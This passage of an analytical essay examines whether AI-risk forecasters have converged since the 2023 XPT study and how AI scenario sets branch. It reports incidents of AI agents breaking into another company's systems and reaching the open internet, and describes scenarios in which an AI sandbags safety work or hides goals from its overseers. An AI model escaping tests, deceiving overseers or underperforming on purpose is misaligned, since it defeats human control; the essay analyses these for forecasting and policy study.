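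But the argument doesn't hold by logic alone. The restaurant lease was a nearly perfect crux, and Ana and Ben disagreed by 50 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Alice gives transformative economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. Both would put the chance of extinction at 90% if that growth happened and below 1% if it didn't, so learning whether it happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement. Strong cruxes exist when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean.

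The 2023 participants disagreed widely about whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant put the probability at 43% and the median skeptic at 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

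The concerned group's median forecast was an 80% chance that, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The skeptics' median was 10%. This was the largest difference between the groups' medians on any question, but in each group the median person's forecast of catastrophe would have been the same whether or not the government introduced the requirement.

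## Whether events since 2023 have moved the two sides

By their own forecasts, participants in the 2023 study would disagree almost as much in 2030 as they did when it ended. About half of that time has passed. The best check would be to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts. Without that, the available evidence is how some earlier short-range forecasts turned out, whether the events in the 2023 questions have come closer to happening, and how newer panels have answered similar questions.

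### Short-range forecasts that have come due

The XPT's experts and superforecasters have so far been about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

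| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate each time. AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'.

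On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, though the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change seems to have made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate, which may be why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

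Results outside AI also matter for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would involve weapons, factories and governments. Part of the 2023 skeptics' case was that those things change slowly even when software changes quickly. The hydrogen forecasts slightly support that view.

FRI also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. It divided the XPT's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of various disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't directly test whether the people who foresaw the AI results were also the most worried, because the accuracy scores covered climate and weapons as well as AI. On the four AI results, the experts, who were the more worried group, did better. I think this is only modest evidence for their view, because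 all four results probably reflect one underlying surprise, that AI was improving faster than expected.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar result when it compared survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines predicted the year slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters can evidently agree about the next year of progress while disagreeing by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

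### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps or along fairly smooth trends. They looked for an early event on which their predictions differed, and chose the question of whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

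The gold-level results came at the last Olympiad that counted, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast. The event was about twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a 10% chance of being right, and Christiano's 90%, should have raised the first figure to about 18%. If no system had won gold, that person should have lowered it to 9.2%. The bet could only be a weak test, because both men thought the event unlikely and their probabilities weren't far apart.

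The XPT groups accidentally provided a sharper test, because the experts had thought an early gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Still, someone who believes in smooth trends can accept the result and decide that the trend was steeper than it looked. Christiano and Yudkowsky were both already worried about AI when they made their bet, which tested how AI would progress. Linking that to catastrophe takes a further argument, for example that sudden jumps leave people no time to correct mistakes.

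### The 2023 questions in October 2026

The table shows how some of the 2023 questions stand. The forecasts are the group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues published, with the concerned group's figure first. The third column gives the forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes. All the questions except the one about world output are due by 2030.

| Question, in brief | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | October 2026 |
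|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Unclear |
| A leading model gives a significant example of power-seeking, showing it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | Arguably met on power-seeking, unclear on deception |
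| Developers try to disable or destroy their own system, costing at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Unclear |
| An AI forecasts more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | Due in 2030, arguably close |
| An AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Unclear |
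| The US carries out at least five of Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas | 36% / 50% | 18% / 0.10% | Unclear |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | Apparently not met |
| International agreements enforce a pause in AI capabilities research for at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | Not met |
| An AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | Not met |
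| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | Due in 2030 |
| World output in some year before the end of 2070 exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | Not met |

The three questions at the top relate most closely to the incidents of summer 2026. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents, and METR and OpenAI described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

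The METR question comes true only if METR or a similar group concludes that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or something close to them. Breaking out of a test and into another company's computers is relevant to some of this, but it doesn't show that the agents could keep copies of themselves running while people tried to switch them off. An investigation of one incident also isn't a general finding about what leading models can do.

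The deception question is hard to settle because researchers can fail to notice something without having been deceived. The shutdown question counts hacking as a power-seeking behavior, so the incident seems to qualify if the model cost enough. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy "an AI system". If a company stops a group of agents and keeps the underlying model, it could reasonably say that this does or doesn't count. FRI wrote both questions for ten-minute forecasts, not to settle a case like this.

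Suppose a judge counted both the shutdown and deception questions as met. The 2023 forecasts imply that the median skeptic would move from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. The concerned group's median would be 30% after a yes on the shutdown question and 18% after a yes on the deception question. So even on this reading, which favors the concerned side, the participants had predicted that events like these would leave them nearly as far apart as before. A yes on the METR question would move the skeptics more.

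The response to the 2026 incidents may also reassure some of the concerned side, as political attention to AI did in 2023. According to insider.gr, after the incidents OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators. Someone who found the incidents alarming and the response reassuring could end up about as concerned as before. Amodei's appeal also suggests that no general testing requirement was in force, though the concerned group's median forecast had given one an 80% chance by 2030.

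### Forecasting and mathematics

AI forecasting has improved a lot since 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. An earlier review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, still put the best human forecasters ahead, but the median member of the public had already fallen from second to 22nd on FRI's ForecastBench leaderboard in the year to October 2025.

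*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, argues that FRI's summary of a survey made superforecasters sound more confident about AI overtaking them than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but anyone can check its complaint against the survey report. The 2023 question specifies a contest in 2030 against a team of ten, with half of the questions lacking a long run of past data, so success on existing leaderboards makes a yes more likely but not certain.

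These systems might one day help with the disagreement by forecasting on cruxes without belonging to either camp, but they aren't ready yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, when FRI tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement.

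The mathematics question shows that an impressive result can be a poor crux. The skeptics thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned group did, and a yes would barely change the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no (20% compared with 23.75%). Olympiad results don't count towards a yes, because the problems already have solutions. A claimed proof wouldn't be enough either, since a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that the key pieces had come from prompting an AI.

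### What forecasters expect now

The best evidence that people have changed their minds comes from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, some of them rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

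According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 among the 264 people in the two groups who answered both times. The gap between the groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. For 74% of participants, the second answer was within one point of the first. It was more than one point higher for 15% and more than one point lower for 11%.

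The two groups now hardly differ on artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so a person who held the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

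The superforecasters also expected faster near-term progress. They forecast that by 2028 an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts said 2030. Both groups forecast that AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

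Yet about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected both slower progress and less danger than experts did, so the first could have explained the second. In the panel, they expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do and are still more optimistic. This at most suggests that their optimism doesn't depend on expecting slower progress, because the two surveys used different people and an overall positive effect is compatible with a small chance of disaster.

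People who already expected powerful AI soon changed their views less. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters say their timelines have shortened only slightly, although better modeling and evidence have made them somewhat more confident. This fits the usual pattern in which a surprise changes the views of the people who least expected it.

### Newer estimates of catastrophe

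Estimates of danger are harder to compare than timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that LEAP's members have also forecast the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. That is close to the XPT's catastrophe question. According to insider.gr, a Bloomberg article treats FRI's surveys as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone, and concludes that it probably won't but that the odds are still worryingly high. LEAP's panel isn't made up of the XPT's participants, so a different median wouldn't by itself show that anyone had changed sides.

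Tetlock is now involved in a project that puts such questions to AI forecasters. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that they give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. The XPT's superforecasters had put a catastrophe of about that size at 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, and its AI experts at 0.35% and 5%. Since the new figures are upper limits, they don't show which group the AI forecasters are closer to. The project also covers much smaller disasters, such as those that kill a thousand people, which happen often enough for the forecasts to be checked.

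Surveys of AI researchers still show a wide spread in their estimates of the risk. In a December 2024 survey described in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, a quarter put it at 25% or more, and the median was 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to learn the arguments. The 2023 skeptics studied the arguments and hardly changed their minds, which favors the second explanation, at least for people like them.

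Some recent numbers show less of a shift toward concern than they seem to, because they rest on a broad definition of catastrophe. In late 2025, an MIT study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that "catastrophe" included losses of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as well as a million deaths. A 2023 skeptic could accept much of this without raising their forecast of extinction.

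Public statements are no better evidence of a shift. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Harford points out that insiders had voiced such fears for years, and suggests that this statement may have attracted so much attention because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knew how to make the estimate.

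One question in the 2023 study was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their forecasts of catastrophe had halved. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% and the skeptics' was 3%. Soares is very unlikely to be one of the three. He and Yudkowsky published a book in 2025 arguing that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Three of the other four would therefore have to announce a large change. A private change of mind would not count, because the question depends on what the researchers say.

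### What can be inferred before 2030

A list of questions like this one gives a lopsided picture halfway through, because a question can resolve as yes at any time before its deadline but as no only when the deadline passes. Anyone who counts the questions that have come true so far can therefore easily miss the evidence from events that haven't happened.

The lack of a major AI disaster so far is weak evidence for now. The concerned group's median forecast was 17% for a single AI disaster that kills more than 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. If the danger were equally high throughout the forecast period, getting halfway through without such a disaster would reduce the chance to about 9%. Using the group's median forecasts of catastrophe, 32% if such a disaster happens and 22% if it doesn't, the overall forecast would fall from 23.7% to 22.9%. Most concerned people expect the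 danger to grow as AI improves, so the drop should be even smaller.

The evidence on speed is stronger. AI has improved faster than both groups in the XPT expected, and the superforecasters were more surprised. The superforecasters on FRI's newer panel have also raised their expectations more than the experts have. But in 2023 both sides already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, so they weren't mainly disagreeing about whether it would arrive. Earlier arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2100, which should matter to skeptics who mainly argued that there wasn't enough time for one this century. It should matter less to those who thought that killing everyone would be hard or that people would respond in time.

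People can also interpret the same progress differently. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander responds to the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that solve some problems and not others, and that any such system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will at some point surpass humans. Both have watched the same succession of models since 2019, but Alexander expects the trend to continue, while Pinker doubts that there is a single quantity to extrapolate.

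Other skeptics question the forecasts themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are no more rigorous now than they were in 2024, because no validated method produces them. One of its two authors advises FRI's panel and thinks highly of it, so the objection isn't to forecasting in general. On this view, neither faster progress on tests nor a panel's median is a reason to adopt a higher estimate.

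More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. FRI will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. The shorter record didn't show such a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record in 2030 should count in favor of someone's forecast for 2100.

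## Two ways to branch a scenario set

Governments and research groups write scenarios partly to plan before anyone has settled who is right about AI. An official who can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 0.1% can still describe several futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. Scenario writers have two quite different ways of deciding what distinguishes those futures.

Some writers split the future at an event with a date. In the restaurant example, the landlord renews the lease next spring in one story and refuses in the other, and by summer both Ana and Ben will know which story they are in. Other writers split it at an assumption about how the world works. The owner is good at business in one story and hopeless in the other, and the two stories may have the same lease, menu and half-empty dining room for years. We can call these splits event forks and assumption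 forks.

In AI scenarios, an event fork might be whether a model passes a particular test by 2028, whether an AI system causes a major accident, or whether a government orders a pause. An assumption fork might be whether greater intelligence brings control over the world, whether capable systems come to pursue goals of their own, or how fast society can adapt.

### Writing the branches

A writer who uses event forks needs a list of possible events, with dates and rules for deciding whether each has happened. The writer starts in the present, tells the story as far as the first event, and then continues it once for each outcome. FRI's conditional trees are the simplest version, with a forecast at the end of each path instead of a story. Readers learn which branch they are on from the event's outcome, so other signposts are useful only as early warning. Updating is simple because, once the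 date passes, the writer only has to delete the branch that didn't happen and look for the next event on the one that did.

A writer who uses assumption forks starts from questions that experts disagree about, picks contrasting answers, and works out what the world would look like in, say, 2030 if each answer were true. The writer chooses signposts last, and they are harder to find because a useful one has to be more likely under one assumption than under the other. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that capable systems will pursue goals of their own. If a certain kind of incident is 30% likely in a world where they do and 20% likely in a world where they don't, seeing one should move the official from 50–50 to 60–40. If it is 90% likely in both worlds, seeing one should leave the odds unchanged. Updating therefore means shifting weight between branches, and evidence rarely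 rules one out.

In either design, each new fork can double the number of branches. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which officials developed in 2023 and published in 2025, started from five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The office's successor report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how officials and more than 70 experts narrowed the possible combinations. Two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. They eliminated 19 that seemed implausible or incoherent, and the experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they thought most diverse and informative. The final set omits eight combinations that passed the first screening, so a future's absence from the set is poor evidence that it is unlikely.

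### How each design fails

An event fork fails when both branches end in much the same way. If Ben thinks the owner can't run a business, he will think the restaurant will probably close in either branch of a story that splits at the lease. Writers can easily miss this problem because a story needs its turning point to matter, so they supply reasons why it does. Readers who reject those reasons won't see why the endings are so different.

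An assumption fork fails when no event ever shows which branch is correct. Each camp can fit whatever happens into the branch it already favored, and in 2030 the official still has the same branches with the same weights. The failure is worst when one branch involves concealment, because both branches then predict reassuring evidence. *AI 2027* and the newer UK set each contain a concealment branch.

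### A vote in October 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it forward from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They finished a disastrous ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from "roughly the same premises". The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, describes it as one of many possible futures and says it was meant to be an accurate prediction, not a recommendation.

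By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Training has rewarded Agent-4 more reliably for succeeding at tasks than for being honest, and its goals have come to differ from the ones the company intended. A weaker AI that monitors it finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back. A memo about this leaks in October. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or, in the AI Futures Project's summary, go back to a less capable model. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by the end of the year humans have probably lost their last chance to control their future. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to the less capable model.

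This is an event fork dated well before 2030, but people outside the company might not be able to tell which way it had gone. In the race ending, OpenBrain announces additional safety measures, and outsiders can't know that these are quick fixes. The fork also exists only because the company catches Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it, in which case there would be no memo and no vote.

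The two endings share the assumptions that make the vote important. In both, Agent-4 is already working against the company when the committee meets, and automated research has made algorithmic progress about 50 times faster. The race ending also assumes that a clever enough system can outmaneuver the people overseeing it. A skeptic who rejects these assumptions would expect a third ending, in which the committee votes to continue and nothing terrible happens. Through much of 2028, the race ending looks much like this. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, people are happy to let AI replace them at work, and AI safety researchers have become a joke because the disasters they predicted haven't occurred. At that point, an ordinary observer could see very little that would show whether the skeptic was right.

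*AI 2027* also contains many checkable forecasts for the period before the fork. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. Forecasts like these are useful for judging the speed of progress, but they can't show which ending is more likely, because both endings follow the same opening.

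In July 2026 the group published a follow-up, "Plan A", that recommends a course of action. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) until 2040. Alexander, who did some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the whole plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China. Such an agreement would make a good event fork, since everyone would know whether the two governments had announced it. Whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks would depend largely on the assumptions that both endings of *AI 2027* share.

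### Forks in the speed of progress

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consulted experts and extended past trends, and they consider all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities. Each has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960, illustrates a stall, and the falling cost of DNA sequencing illustrates acceleration.

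The table shows their figures for the length of software tasks, measured by how long a human expert would take, that AI would complete more than half the time in mid-2030.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
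| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The stalled scenario implies a starting point of about two hours. The other figures follow from METR's estimate, at the time, that task lengths were doubling about every seven months. The period from autumn 2025 to mid-2030 is about 57 months, or just over eight doublings, which turns two hours into roughly 560 hours. That is about 24 days only if a day means 24 hours, so the table's "2 days" must mean about 48 hours of human work.

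A reader can check numbers like these almost immediately. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, says leading systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. That is three times the length the stalled scenario allows for 2030, and well ahead of the other three scenarios, since two hours doubling every seven months would have reached only three or four hours by then. METR's figure covers one kind of task, and its estimates for the best models are uncertain, but the gap is large.

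Still, this result rules out only the number attached to the stalled scenario. Progress could stop in 2027 at a higher level, and a writer could keep the branch by changing the 4 to a 40. Hobbs and colleagues say such a stall could come from technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. A planner who saw progress stop in 2028 would want to know the cause, because a technical barrier might last for decades while a new government could reverse a policy within weeks.

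Of the sets discussed here, the OECD's has the forks easiest to observe by 2030. The upper two branches may be hard to tell apart by task length, since the paper reports nothing more precise than "more than a month", but it also scores AI in each future on nine abilities, with 5 as roughly human level. AI reaches 5 on seven of them if progress accelerates and on none if it merely continues. None of the branches addresses the main dispute over risk. If progress accelerates, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change, and work with people "where necessary". A concerned reader and a skeptic could agree in 2030 that this had happened and disagree completely about whether it was dangerous.

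The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* credits the paper with contributing to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an international review of the evidence on advanced AI. Some of the report's writers had also advised on the paper. Such a group can probably agree more easily on scenarios limited to capability.

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook covering the next 36 months, also branches on speed and has the most explicit arrangements for updating. The institute compares three projections of AI progress with incoming news, and its latest review was on August 6, 2026. The underlying study lists the drivers the institute monitors, what would trigger an update, and how often updates should happen. AI tools find and summarize the news and human experts check the results, though the institute warns that some developments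 may be missing or misread. The institute doesn't claim to offer full scenarios, and it treats capability as only one central driver of what will happen. The outlook can attach clear signposts to its projections partly because it leaves out most of the consequences.

### Five UK futures on six scales

The UK's 2026 scenarios try to describe the consequences too. The Government Office for Science scored each one from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. High scores mean faster progress, wider access to leading systems, better security, more use, more job losses and more international cooperation.

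| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Most of these differences should be visible by 2030. Statistics would show whether unemployment had reached recession levels, as in Transformation Economy, or stayed stable, as in Augmented Growth. Anyone could measure the gap between freely downloadable models and the leading commercial ones, which grows wide in some scenarios and nearly closes in Open Frontier. But many of the differences emerge late. Progress slows only after 2028 in the first two scenarios, and AI can do most remote work only from 2029 in Transformation Economy, so the clearest signs might not appear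 until a year or so before the period ends.

The office leaves policy teams to choose their own signposts, advising them to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. It also says that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios, so the country may not be on any single branch. That matters less for the office's main purpose, which is to test whether a policy would work in all five scenarios. Because the scenarios are meant for testing policies, they leave out any action by the UK government, which excludes the events that the intended readers have the most power over.

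The office concludes that AI capabilities will continue to increase, but this finding was built into its design. It defined even the lowest capability score as "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026, so all five scenarios had to include an increase. Four months earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had treated a plateau at about the 2025 level as plausible.

The deepest assumption is in Take-Off, the only scenario in which AI surpasses experts at almost everything. Its leading system picked up goals during training that conflict with human control, and it hides them. Incidents seem isolated and fixes seem to work. Officials in Augmented Growth would also remember dangerous incidents and fixes, but their fixes really did work. They could distinguish the two worlds by capability and cooperation, but might not be able to by the security record. No scenario combines a capability score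 of 5 with good security, though many of the skeptics in the 2023 study expected powerful AI to arrive and people to keep it under control. Open Frontier does include rogue systems at the lowest capability score, so loss of control in the set isn't purely a result of superhuman ability.

The update shows how slowly forks of this kind change, even over three years of rapid developments in AI. Officials reviewed the five uncertainties from 2023 and decided that they still covered the main questions. They made job losses a separate category, moved limits on computing power and data under capability, and renamed several headings. They also rewrote all the evidence and every story, and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

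The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set in a similar way, starting with a systematic method and then refining the results with outside experts. CFG arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development is, both of which people could observe to some extent by 2030. Its press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*, claims more than this method can support. Choosing five scenarios can't show that a sixth is impossible, especially when one of the five is a plateau caused partly by a shortage of data.

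### One fork between two worldviews

*What If?*, an essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, relies almost entirely on an assumption fork. In its two scenarios for 2026 and beyond, AI is either an "economic singularity", which transforms the economy abruptly, or a "normal technology", which spreads at about the pace of earlier inventions. The essay recommends looking for strategies that would survive either outcome and watching for "news from the future", the scenario planners' term for present events that hint at what is coming.

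Many news items fit both worldviews. If a bank replaced half its analysts with AI agents next year, someone expecting a singularity would see the beginning of one, while someone expecting a normal technology would see an ordinary early adopter. Several years of extremely fast economic growth would be much harder to explain as normal. But if that growth hadn't arrived by 2030, anyone who still expected a singularity could predict a later date.

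## What the findings imply for choosing scenario branches

The METR question was the strongest convergent crux in the 2023 study, so it is a fair test of what an event fork can do. In a hypothetical scenario set with a single fork, METR either finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030 or doesn't. The group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues published give estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 on each branch.

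| | METR finds the abilities | METR doesn't | Yes branch ÷ no branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 22.78% | 1.1 |
| Skeptics | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Concerned ÷ skeptics | 25 | 228 | |

The concerned group's estimate is about 1.1 times as high on the yes branch as on the no branch, while the skeptics' is 10 times as high. The concerned group's estimate is 25 times the skeptics' on the yes branch and about 228 times theirs on the no branch. How worried a reader should be therefore depends far more on which group they believe than on which branch comes true. Both groups also expect the no branch, where the ratio between them is larger. Its median probability is 75% in the concerned group and 99% among the skeptics.

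A scenario whose yes branch ended in disaster and whose no branch ended in prosperity would not match what either group believes.

### What the fork can tell a reader

The fork works as an alarm for skeptics but tells the concerned group very little.

An undecided reader can learn more from METR's result than either group can, because the groups disagree about how likely the finding is. A reader who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right would put the chance of the finding at 13%, halfway between the concerned group's 25% and the skeptics' 1%, and the chance of catastrophe at about 12%. If METR then reported the abilities, the reader should become 96% confident in the concerned group and raise the forecast of catastrophe to 24%. If METR did not find them, confidence in the concerned group should fall to 43% and the forecast to 10%.

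This calculation assumes that the group with the better forecast for 2030 also has the better forecast for 2100, which nobody has shown. If accuracy for 2030 did not predict accuracy for 2100, the reader should keep trusting the groups equally. The forecast would then be 13% on the yes branch and 11% on the no branch, and the fork would be nearly as uninformative as it is for the concerned group.

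The medians also don't belong to any one person. The table repeats the calculation for two actual pairs of participants.

| | Concerned: yes ÷ no | Skeptic: yes ÷ no | Concerned ÷ skeptic if yes | Concerned ÷ skeptic if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group medians | 1.1 | 10 | 25 | 228 |
| Yael and Blake | 1.6 | 1.1 | 139 | 99 |
| Riley and Flint | 1.5 | 1.2 | 27 | 22 |

In both pairs, the concerned person would move more than the skeptic, and the two would be further apart by ratio if METR found the abilities. The medians suggest the opposite. But in all three rows, the difference between people is much larger than the difference between branches, so this larger difference between people doesn't depend on using the medians.

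### How many signposts it would take

If one event can't carry a person from one camp to the other, perhaps several could. The easiest way to count them is in odds, since each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. For a skeptic, the steps are:

- A forecast of 0.12% is odds of 0.0012, and a forecast of 20% is odds of 0.25. The odds would have to grow about 208-fold.
- A positive METR finding takes the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by 10.1.
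- Two events of that strength would multiply the odds by 102 and bring the skeptic to 11%. Three would multiply them by about 1,030 and bring the skeptic to 55%.

It would take two to three such events to move a skeptic to the concerned group's final median. Moving a concerned person from 20% to 1% would require the odds to fall from 0.25 to 0.0101, a factor of about 25. When METR finds nothing, the median concerned participant goes from 25% to 22.78%, which lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.13. It would take about 26 non-events of that strength to make up the difference, since 1.13 to the 26th power is about 24.

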